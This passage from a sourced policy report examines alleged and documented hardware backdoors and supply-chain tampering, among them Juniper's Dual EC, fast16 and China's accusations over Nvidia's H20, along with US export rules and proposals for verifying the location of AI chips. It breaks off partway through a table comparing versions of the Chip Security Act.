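Juniper Networks, an American company, used the generator in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Juniper said it had chosen its own Q, and it meant to run the output through a second generator to hide the raw output an attacker would need. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues found in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* that a programming error skipped this step, so the raw output appeared in network traffic. In 2012 intruders replaced Juniper's Q with another. This change to a few constants would have let anyone who held the matching d decrypt customers' private connections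 by intercepting the traffic.

Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorized code, which included a way to log in remotely without a valid account. Matthew Green, one of the researchers who analyzed the code, explained in Cryptography Engineering's *On the Juniper backdoor* (2015) that the intruders had also modified a random number generator that might already have contained a backdoor. A backdoor that is useful to one government can therefore be used by another. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the intruders were a Chinese hacking group and that Juniper had adopted the generator at the Pentagon's request. Neither government has confirmed this.

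The 2012 change fits none of the four threat models neatly. The intruders edited Juniper's code and so deceived both the designer and its customers. Juniper was better placed to find a hidden weakness than Crypto AG's customers were, because it had earlier versions of the code and a strong reason to search them.

### The explosive pagers of 2024

On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, exploded almost simultaneously in Lebanon and Syria. Hand-held radios exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured more than 3,000. In November, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged approving the pager operation.

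The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, which said a Hungarian firm had made them under licence. The New York Times reported that the Hungarian firm was a front for Israeli intelligence. According to Reuters, the makers had hidden a thin sheet of explosive between the battery cells. Hezbollah ran some pagers through airport scanners without raising an alarm. Some users noticed that the batteries drained too quickly, but the group kept handing out the pagers.

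The pager operation, like Crypto AG, is a case of a designer deceiving the customer. Public accounts differ on where the pagers were assembled and how much each company in the supply chain knew. Hezbollah had chosen pagers because it feared that Israel could track mobile phones, so the Israelis built a product for a customer who was already suspicious. The case is a poor guide to computer chips because the payload was explosive in a battery and nobody had to change a circuit.

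### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip was an open proposal for government access, so buyers could know about that access. In April 1993 the White House announced the chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of it. Investigators with legal authority could ask for both halves, combine them and decrypt the user's calls.

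Buyers still had to trust that the government had no second way to decrypt their calls, because the NSA kept the encryption algorithm secret and made the chip hard to take apart. The government's known access was also unreliable. Each call carried a block of data that allowed decryption, with a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that a user could find a false block with a valid checksum after about 65,000 tries and so prevent investigators from decrypting the call. Few people outside the US government bought the telephones, and the plan had ended by 1996.

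### Trackers in AI server shipments

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips to detect smuggling to China. Two people with direct knowledge of the practice said it covered only shipments under investigation, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). Five others in the server trade knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips, according to the Reuters text in Maritime Professional. They said the trackers were usually in the packaging, but did not know who had installed them or where along the shipping route. Reuters also described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with smaller devices inside the servers themselves.

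Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) reports that some of the trackers were as big as a smartphone and that US law enforcement has used trackers on other goods for decades. Dell said it knew of no such government programme. Xinhua, China's state news agency, published a commentary accusing Washington of turning the chip trade into a surveillance game. The Fortune report appeared two weeks after Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip.

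The evidence for the trackers is good but weaker than for the NSA's interceptions, because it comes from anonymous accounts and not from an official document. Both cases involve interference with equipment in transit. A tracker reports a shipment's location and doesn't affect what the chips compute. But an agent who can open a server to hide a tracker could also access its circuit boards and firmware, so a Chinese buyer who finds a tracker has reason to inspect the rest of the machine.

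### fast16

In April 2026 SentinelLABS, the research arm of the American security company SentinelOne, published *fast16*, an analysis of malware that made computers produce wrong answers. *fast16* dates the malware's main components to 2005. The malware spread from machine to machine within a network, waited for certain engineering programs to start, and then altered their code in memory using a table of 101 rules. *fast16* points out that a check on a separate, clean computer would have exposed the errors. The malware's spread through the network made a clean computer harder to find.

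Symantec's *Fast16* identified two of the programs as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, commercial products that simulate crashes and explosions. The malware acted only on simulated detonations in which the material reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only when compressed in a nuclear implosion. One routine then gradually reduced the calculated stresses, down to 1% of their true values at a density of 60. If the decline was linear, the reported stresses would be about 3% too low at a density of 31 and about 10% too low at 33. The physicist David Albright told Zetter, in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, that engineers would probably not have found a reduction of 1 to 5% unusual. They might have concluded that their bomb design was failing.

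The malware's existence and effect are not seriously disputed, because anyone can study the file, but its author and target are inferred. The name fast16 appears in a leaked NSA list of software that the agency's hackers were supposed to leave alone, which suggests that the United States or an ally made it. Albright thinks the target was Iran, given the malware's date and focus on uranium, but he could not rule out North Korea or Syria.

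In *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, the Chinese security company Antiy praises SentinelOne's technical work but argues that its timing served American psychological warfare in the Middle East. Antiy also rejects the claim that fast16 came five years before Stuxnet, the American and Israeli malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Antiy is right on this point. Zetter, a journalist who wrote a book about Stuxnet, dates the development of both to about the same time.

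The attackers behind fast16 changed ordinary commercial software after the target had installed it. No supplier shipped fast16 in a product, so it falls outside the four threat models. It is relevant to AI hardware because a state went to great trouble to make computationally intensive calculations slightly wrong, and kept the method out of public view for two decades.

### Supermicro, ProASIC3 and other disputed cases

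In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had put tiny chips on server motherboards made in China for Supermicro, an American company. The magazine cited 17 anonymous sources and said that the servers had reached about 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the report, and an outside firm hired by Supermicro found no such chips. American and British security officials said they had no reason to doubt the denials. The Intercept reported that two of the experts Bloomberg had named were sceptical. Bloomberg stood by its story.

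The threat would be the same as from a dishonest foundry, except that the circuit board would be altered instead of the chip, and Supermicro could compare a suspect board with its own drawings. Nobody has publicly produced an altered board, which counts heavily against the story, since an operation on that scale should have left altered boards in many companies' hands. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher who dismissed the report, nevertheless thought the attack it described would have worked.

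In the ProASIC3 dispute, by contrast, the function exists and the argument is about its purpose. The ProASIC3 is an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the customer can configure after buying it. It was made by the American company Actel, which Microsemi later bought. In 2012 Skorobogatov and Woods reported in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* that they had found undocumented commands through the chip's test port. They analysed the chip's side channels, the physical traces of its activity, to extract the key that unlocks the commands. Because the function was in the silicon, no firmware update could remove it.

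An early draft got out in May 2012, and blogs announced that Chinese manufacturers were putting backdoors into American military chips. Skorobogatov called this a rumour in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*. Schneier (2012) used a cautious headline, *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*. Microsemi replied that the function was an internal test facility and that it disabled the facility in every chip it shipped. The researchers disputed this. If the function was deliberate, the designer deceived the customer, but no evidence points to a government. The simpler explanation is that somebody failed to properly lock a factory test feature, which chip makers need to find faults.

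The evidence for a military kill switch is weaker still. After Israel bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria in 2007, commentators guessed that chips in the Syrian radar contained an off switch. In 2008, the magazine IEEE Spectrum quoted an anonymous American contractor who said a European chip maker had built a remote kill switch into its processors. No public evidence has since emerged to support either claim.

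### No public case of an altered AI chip

No government, company or researcher has publicly shown that a state altered an AI chip, or that a commercial foundry inserted a hardware trojan into a customer's design. Researchers built the trojans in the research literature for experiments.

How much the lack of public reports should reassure a buyer depends on how likely such an operation would be to become public. If p is the initial estimate of the chance that one exists, and q is the chance that it would be public by now if it did, then the chance that one exists given no public reports is p(1 − q)/(1 − pq). Starting from 10%, the lack of reports lowers the chance to about 1% if exposure was 90% likely, but only to about 8% if exposure was 20% likely. The 10% is arbitrary, but past operations give some idea of q.

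| Operation | Began | Became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG's rigged electronic machines | 1967 | 1995 in part; 2020 in full | 28 to 53 years |
| NSA interception of shipments | 2010 or earlier | 2014 | At least 4 years |
| Altered constants in Juniper's firewalls | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |
| fast16 | About 2005 | 2026 | About 21 years |

The table includes only operations that became public, so the typical delay before exposure is probably longer. AI chips have been subject to export controls only since 2022, a short time by comparison. Leaks and internal files, not inspections of the finished equipment, exposed Crypto AG and the interceptions. US intelligence agencies told their government in a secret 2009 estimate, later published by The Intercept, that they lacked the access and technology to detect supply-chain operations reliably.

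Most documented operations are American or allied, partly because Snowden leaked NSA files and nobody has leaked a comparable set from China. The public evidence about China is mostly suspicion. A 2012 page on the American intelligence wiki mentions malicious versions of the BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer, from the Chinese military, and lists two suppliers' products as "compromised". The Intercept cautions that this word may mean only that the products had known flaws. The NSA broke into Huawei's networks to look for links with the Chinese military, but press reports on the operation cited no evidence of such links.

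The silence also has a more reassuring explanation. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told The Intercept that altering a product during design or manufacture is very risky for the attacker, who usually has safer alternatives. Any customer's laboratory could find a trojan in a foundry's chips, so an agency that wanted data from one AI company would probably try to steal a password first.

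## Why have export controls made buyers suspect AI chips?

Export controls give the US government a continuing interest in where a chip goes after it is sold, because a chip licensed for one buyer may end up with another. The government therefore has a reason to want chips that report their location or stop working if they reach an unauthorized buyer, and some American politicians have openly called for such chips. In 2025, Chinese officials cited these politicians' statements when they raised the possibility of backdoors in Nvidia's chips.

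### The H20 dispute

After the United States tightened its export limits in late 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 to be slow enough to sell in China without a licence. In April 2025 Washington required a licence anyway, "for the indefinite future", and Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion, according to TRT World (2025). In July Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced in Beijing that the Trump administration had reversed the decision. Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC, according to DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*.

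US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly defended the reversal by describing the H20 as not advanced and arguing that selling it could slow Huawei's growth in China. Chinese scepticism about the chip then rose sharply, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after the reversal, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20 and submit supporting documents. The agency cited US lawmakers' calls for exported chips to have tracking functions, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The lawmakers' proposal was the Chip Security Act, which two House members had introduced that May. Tang (2025)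 noted in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* that the regulator did not name the experts.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". On August 5 it published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argued that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers, and compared one to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. It accepted optional, owner-controlled software such as monitoring and diagnostic tools, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning against hiding anything in hardware. The statement contained nothing that a customer could test. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, had asked for "convincing security proofs", according to Notebookcheck's *China linked social media account escalates criticism of Nvidia H20 AI chips*.

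Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, argued in *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025) that Washington had learned from the failure of the Clipper chip to arrange its backdoors discreetly. The article ended by suggesting that consumers could choose not to buy Nvidia's H20.

Officials were already giving Chinese companies similar advice. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the authorities had sent notices to a range of firms over the previous few weeks. They most strongly discouraged using the chip for government or national security work. Nvidia told investors that it had sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, and that H20 sales in the next quarter were about $50 million. At the prices reported then, $50 million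 would buy a few thousand chips.

### What the accusation rested on

The Chinese government has published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20. A reader's comment under Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* quotes the China analyst Paul Triolo as sceptical of the claim because the announcement gave so little detail.

Yuyuantiantan's article gave more detail, but only about what someone could build. A circuit in the H20's power management module could cut the power after a set number of hours, or when the temperature or voltage reached a chosen value. Altered firmware could prevent the chip from starting if the chip was in the wrong place or lacked authorisation. An update to CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers rely on, could deliver the command to activate a hidden function.

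The article's simplest example was a chip that shuts down after 500 hours of use. A data centre running its chips day and night would reach 500 hours in about three weeks, and Chinese companies had been using H20s since 2024, so they would have noticed. A much longer count, or a trigger that depends on an outside signal, would be harder to rule out.

The article also cited a report by the think tank CNAS, which found that leading chips from Nvidia and others already had many of the functions needed for "on-chip governance". This means built-in mechanisms for enforcing rules about a chip's use, such as licences that expire. The functions CNAS described are building blocks, and they include ordinary security features such as a root of trust. A chip that checks signatures on its firmware has part of what a remote shutdown would need, but this doesn't mean anyone has built a remote shutdown.

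CNAS had also suggested looser export controls for companies that adopted such mechanisms. Yuyuantiantan linked this proposal to Washington's decision to allow H20 sales to China again, which it found suspicious. The article offered no evidence of a bargain between Nvidia and the government, and the administration's stated reason, competition with Huawei, is enough to explain the decision.

Chinese laboratories could have bought an H20 and taken it apart. They may have found nothing, not looked thoroughly, or found something and kept quiet to protect their methods. The lack of a published finding is therefore only weak evidence in Nvidia's favour, especially since customers have no reference design to compare the chip with.

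### A security worry or help for Chinese chip makers

Beijing had some good reasons to worry. American lawmakers were proposing compulsory tracking, and the NSA had intercepted exported network equipment before. A hidden shutdown function in the H20 would cause no "collateral damage", as Yuyuantiantan put it, because Nvidia made the chip almost entirely for China. Crypto AG had secretly made secure and insecure versions of its machines for different governments, and export controls gave Nvidia a lawful reason to make a separate version for one country.

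Other parts of the Chinese case had little to do with backdoors. The same article complained that the H20 had only about 20% of the computing power of Nvidia's H100 and delivered 0.37 trillion calculations per second per watt, below the Chinese energy-saving standard of 0.5. Lutnick and Bessent had also given Beijing a commercial reason to reject the chip by saying that it would take sales from Huawei. By December 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had concluded that China was also rejecting the faster H200 in favour of its own chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

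A government that feared hidden functions would keep the chips away from sensitive users and worry less about sales to everyone else, while one protecting its industry would limit total sales and steer the remaining demand to domestic suppliers. The notices about the H20 seem to reflect security fears, since they were strictest about state and security work. Beijing's treatment of the H200 in 2026 looks more like industrial policy. According to a report by The Information, summarised in The AZB's *600,000 Nvidia H200 Chips Await Shipment to China Amid Beijing’s Import Curbs*, officials told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training models but wanted them to run the models on domestic processors. Total approvals might stay below 200,000 chips.

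The US licence requirement of April 2025 stopped H20 sales without any hidden circuit, so a Chinese planner could reasonably fear US export controls more than the chip itself. Buying from Huawei protects against both a hidden circuit and a supply cutoff, so the two motives for avoiding US chips overlap.

Chinese customers have said little in public, but their behaviour suggests they were less worried than the regulator. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of another Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500 graphics card. That autumn, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close ties to the Chinese military, reportedly bought several H200s despite being on a US export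 blacklist. When asked about the purchase, the Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the situation, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept*.

### Why H200s had to pass through the United States

Hiding a function in the H200's design would have been less convenient than hiding one in the H20's. The January 2026 rule covers only chips that were already commercially available in the United States, so Chinese buyers got a model that American companies also used. But under the rule, the chips also reached China by an unusual route.

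The Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed licensing only for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, and kept its presumption of denial for shipments from other countries. An H200 that TSMC had made in Taiwan therefore had to enter the United States before it could go to China.

The bureau required this detour largely so that the United States could charge a 25% tariff, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). After the House Foreign Affairs Committee interviewed Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, said that President Trump had personally negotiated a government share of H200 sales with Huang, according to Infobae's *Empresas chinas habrían influido en las condiciones de EEUU para la venta* (2026). He said Teter had warned that there was no legal or constitutional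 way to simply hand over the company's profits, so the administration came up with the tariff.

The rule requires the laboratory to check the chips' declared performance, but not to open a chip, load firmware or record serial numbers. Some of the wording is looser, though. The laboratory certifies the chips' "technical capabilities and functions", and the bureau's explanation introduces the performance figures with "including but not limited to".

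A suspicious buyer would notice that the rule doesn't require sealed crates, a witness for the buyer, or a record of which chips the laboratory handled. The exporter chooses the laboratory, but the bureau can disqualify any laboratory at any time and for any reason, which gives officials leverage over laboratories that depend on this work. Someone with access to the crates could tamper with the shipment as in any other interdiction, for example by swapping a part or changing firmware.

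Routing the chips through the United States mainly makes interception easier, because crates already labelled for Chinese customers arrive there in large numbers. The rule adds less to American power than it might seem, since US agencies had intercepted exports before and Nvidia is subject to US law wherever its chips travel. The buyer can still compare an H200 that came through the United States with one that a customer elsewhere received directly, because both are the same model.

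The rule also gives Washington information about the buyers, because the exporter must describe the physical security of the customer's site and list remote users from China and certain other countries. The bureau will check relevant parts of the exporter's certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate". That phrase probably refers to ordinary enforcement, but Chinese data centre operators could read it as permission for almost anything.

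No Chinese official appears to have said publicly that an American laboratory might tamper with the chips. In December 2025, a month before the rule appeared, Tu Xinquan, a trade scholar at a Beijing university, called concerns about Nvidia's chips "not baseless", as Ma (2025) reported in *Security woes may loom over H200 in China*. In November 2026 the Foreign Ministry objected to the controls themselves, accusing Washington of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and of overstretching the idea of national security, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. The fear of tampering is a reasonable inference from the rule, but it does not appear to be Beijing's stated position.

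Chinese companies had a chance to object in private to the US security conditions for H200 sales. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, sent him draft conditions in early 2026. Teter shared them with Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, collected their edits, and presented their position on a call with US agencies, according to the committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). It is unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of the edits, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). The department said it routinely discusses proposed conditions with licence applicants.

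The public account does not include what the companies wanted to change, so it is unclear whether they complained about the laboratory. It does include their request that Nvidia use two Chinese intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix, which the committee described as reported front companies. Buyers who were very worried about tampering in transit would probably not ask for more intermediaries.

### What factories must report about their customers

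A Chinese company that designs its own AI chips and has them made abroad gives its foundry the complete layout, and since January 2025 US rules have required foundries to investigate their customers. These rules came a few months after analysts found silicon made by TSMC inside a Huawei accelerator, even though US controls barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. The order had apparently come through Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, which denied any business with Huawei.

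Under the rule, foundries and packaging companies need a licence to export certain advanced chips unless they meet one of three conditions. They are set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025):

- A designer that the bureau has approved or authorised attests that the chip is below the performance threshold.
- The foundry packages the chip outside Macau and a group of restricted countries that includes China, and verifies the transistor count.
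- An approved packaging company verifies the transistor count.

Transistor counts matter because they are hard to disguise. A designer could understate a chip's speed on a form, but a chip with very few transistors cannot be a powerful accelerator. The rule's main limit is 30 billion transistors, and an H200 has 80 billion. The factory can estimate the count without studying the circuit by multiplying the chip's area by the transistor density of its manufacturing process.

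The rule requires a vetting form for customers, with further checks if warning signs on the form are unresolved, but it doesn't order foundries to send anyone's layout to the US government. Foundries that make the most tightly controlled chips must also report to the bureau every quarter, according to Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Administration Regulations for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*.

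The rule creates a regular channel between the US government and a factory that holds a Chinese company's designs. It gives the foundry no new opportunity to tamper, since the foundry could always have altered the masks. But a Chinese designer might fear that US officials would use the channel to ask for more than the form requires, such as the layout itself or a small change to it. No public evidence shows that they have. Taiwan's government and TSMC's other customers would have strong reasons to object, because a foundry that altered one customer's chips at Washington's request would lose the trust of all the others.

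### H200 sales in late 2026

The US approved far more H200s than China let in. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow the sales, but in February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that none had taken place, and in July Kessler described exports so far as "minimal". The first deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their American-licensed allowance outside the mainland.

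In November the House committee released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). By then several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

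The estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even if those chips made up all $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October 25, they would have sold for an average of only $4,000 each, far below any reported price for an H200. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sold, or other sellers may have supplied some. The estimate came from two unnamed people and may also be too high.

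Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced the halt in shipments to China on November 17 without explaining it. She later told CNBC that Nvidia no longer shipped the H200 to anyone, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language report *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*. The H200 was already two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, so the halt may have had more to do with the end of the product than with China. Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise told TechCrunch that China had largely refused deliveries even before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

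Neither government was pressing for more chip sales. Trump told reporters on November 20 that the United States wanted to sell only older chips to China and that "we don't mind if none go", as AsiaOne reported in *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China* (2026). Four days earlier, his administration had restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. A Chinese company that rents computing power abroad now depends on American permission.

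### Western suspicion of Chinese chips

American officials have warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend accelerators, mainly on legal grounds. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that Huawei had probably developed or produced the chips in breach of US export controls, so using them could also violate those controls, but it did not allege a backdoor.

Allegations about hidden functions in Chinese technology have focused on equipment other than AI chips. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee urged American companies to avoid Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. The public part of its report relied largely on the companies' links to the state and their incomplete answers to the committee's questions. In 2020 US officials told the Wall Street Journal that Huawei could secretly reach mobile networks through the interfaces that let police tap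 calls. Huawei denied this, and the officials did not publish technical proof. In 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid. The report relied on two unnamed people and did not name the manufacturers.

Britain published more than Washington or Beijing. Specialists at a dedicated centre examined Huawei's telecoms products for years, and in 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious security flaws. Britain's cybersecurity agency did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. The finding reflected badly on Huawei's engineering but gave little support to the claim that Beijing had planted backdoors.

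Nobody has published a comparable study of hidden functions in a Chinese AI accelerator. The Canadian firm TechInsights has opened Huawei's Ascend accelerators, but its best-known findings were about which companies made the silicon, because that was what mattered for export controls.

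## Is a legally required location check a backdoor?

The Chip Security Act, which Chinese officials cited when they questioned Nvidia about the H20, was close to becoming law in December 2026. It would require a way to tell whether AI chips sold abroad have been smuggled to China or certain other countries. One way is location verification, which checks that an exported chip is where its licence says it should be. If the check works remotely, the chip has to respond to someone other than its owner, as a chip with a backdoor would. But the buyer knows about the check, and the chip's response can be very short.

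### How a chip can show where it is

The usual proposal is to measure how long a chip takes to reply to a message:

1. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known position, sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored in its root of trust and sends the signature back.
3. The server checks that the signature came from that particular chip and notes how long the round trip took.
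4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance the chip could be from it.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. Any time the chip spends signing only makes it look farther away. Radio links are faster than fibre, so a more cautious limit would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives 1,500 km.

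Suppose a GPU is licensed for a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and the landmark is in nearby Singapore. Hainan, the closest large piece of Chinese territory, is almost 2,000 km away, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the GPU is not in China. The test is much harder in Hanoi, which is about 150 km from the Chinese border. A landmark there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds, which leaves little time for signing.

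A slow reply proves almost nothing about a chip's location, because internet traffic takes indirect routes and the chip's owner can add delay. If the Johor GPU took 40 milliseconds to reply, it could be anywhere within 4,000 km of the server, an area that includes Johor and much of China. The server can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest result, since a single fast reply is enough for the chip to pass.

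A smuggler might move the GPU to Shenzhen and leave a small computer in Johor to answer for it. This relay defeats a check that accepts a reply from any machine. If the reply must be signed with the GPU's private key, the computer could forward each challenge to Shenzhen, but Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the signature would take at least 26 milliseconds to come back, which is too slow. The relay therefore defeats a signed check only if the smuggler can extract the key and put it on the computer in Johor.

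That depends on the security of the chip's firmware. An attacker may be able to load an old version with a known flaw and use the flaw to get the key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that Nvidia's H100 seems to have some protection against such rollbacks, but that this protection is probably not secure enough, so reliable checks could require new chips.

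The method is more precise when the landmarks are closer. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested it on rented GPUs using RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices around the world. For one Nvidia B200, 169 devices replied. One reported a physically impossible time, probably because its registered position was wrong, and the rest placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The nearest device measured 0.79 milliseconds, which alone put the machine within 79 km of that device. Another test, with fewer and more distant landmarks, could not distinguish Sofia, the claimed location, from Reykjavik. The owners were not trying to hide the machines, so these tests did not measure the method's resistance to cheating.

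The smuggler's simplest option is to stop the chip from responding to location checks. A missing response is suspicious, but chips also stop responding when they are broken, switched off or in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend delay measurements as a continuous first check, followed by a video call or an inspection if something looks wrong. They rate delay measurements and on-site inspections as equally effective, but inspections need far more labour and intrude on the data centre.

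Smugglers can also fool inspectors. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to stand in for the missing ones during inspections. The dummies could not have passed a location check that requires the chip to sign a challenge.

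### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia already has software that does part of this job. Its Fleet Intelligence service, announced in December 2025 and generally available since May 2026, uses a small program called an agent, which the customer installs on each GPU server. The agent sends data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. Nvidia says the agent collects only machine data, such as power use, temperature, memory errors, how busy each GPU is, and which driver and firmware versions are installed. The agent can read this data but cannot change the server's settings. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, and customers can save a sample of the output to see what it sends.

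The service also performs attestation. The agent requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration from the GPU. Any change to the firmware produces a different value. The GPU signs the measurements with a key that traces back to Nvidia's root of trust. Another Nvidia service compares them with reference values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. This happens daily or whenever the customer requests it.

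Attestation can detect that a reseller has altered a GPU's firmware or that a cloud company has swapped one GPU for another. It cannot reveal a function that Nvidia itself put in the firmware, because the reference values would reflect that function too. It also cannot show where the chip is unless someone combines it with a delay measurement.

Fleet Intelligence can monitor Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin data-centre chips, but attestation, which checks a chip's firmware cryptographically, works only with Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Customers therefore cannot use the service to check the firmware of the H200 or H20 this way, because both are Hopper chips.

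Nvidia has said less about how the service determines location. Its May description mentions location only as a way to group machines on the customer's dashboard. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia had developed software that estimates a GPU's position from its telemetry and from network delays, and that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

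Customers choose whether to install the agent and can remove it. The technology writer Skye Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, points out that the software cannot disable a GPU and is unlikely to stop smuggling because operators can decline to use it.

### The requirement for foreign cloud companies

Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some customers in November 2026. It reportedly first told cloud companies in Southeast Asia that they had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to chips. On November 30 it extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool already monitored more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia said it would also keep visiting customers' sites to check that chips were still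 there.

Nvidia did not say when the requirement would begin or how it would verify locations during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It also did not disclose penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A neocloud can still read the agent's code before installing it, but one that depends on Nvidia for its next shipment can no longer easily refuse to install it. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US rules were "another hurdle" and that his company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

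The November announcement came the day before Jensen Huang began testifying to Congress about chip smuggling. Nvidia's industry association had publicly doubted that chip tracking was feasible. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. The announcement makes his account more plausible.

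### What the Chip Security Act would require

The bill has become less strict since it was introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In June, Bill Huizenga, a Republican sponsor, offered another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
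|---|---|---|---|
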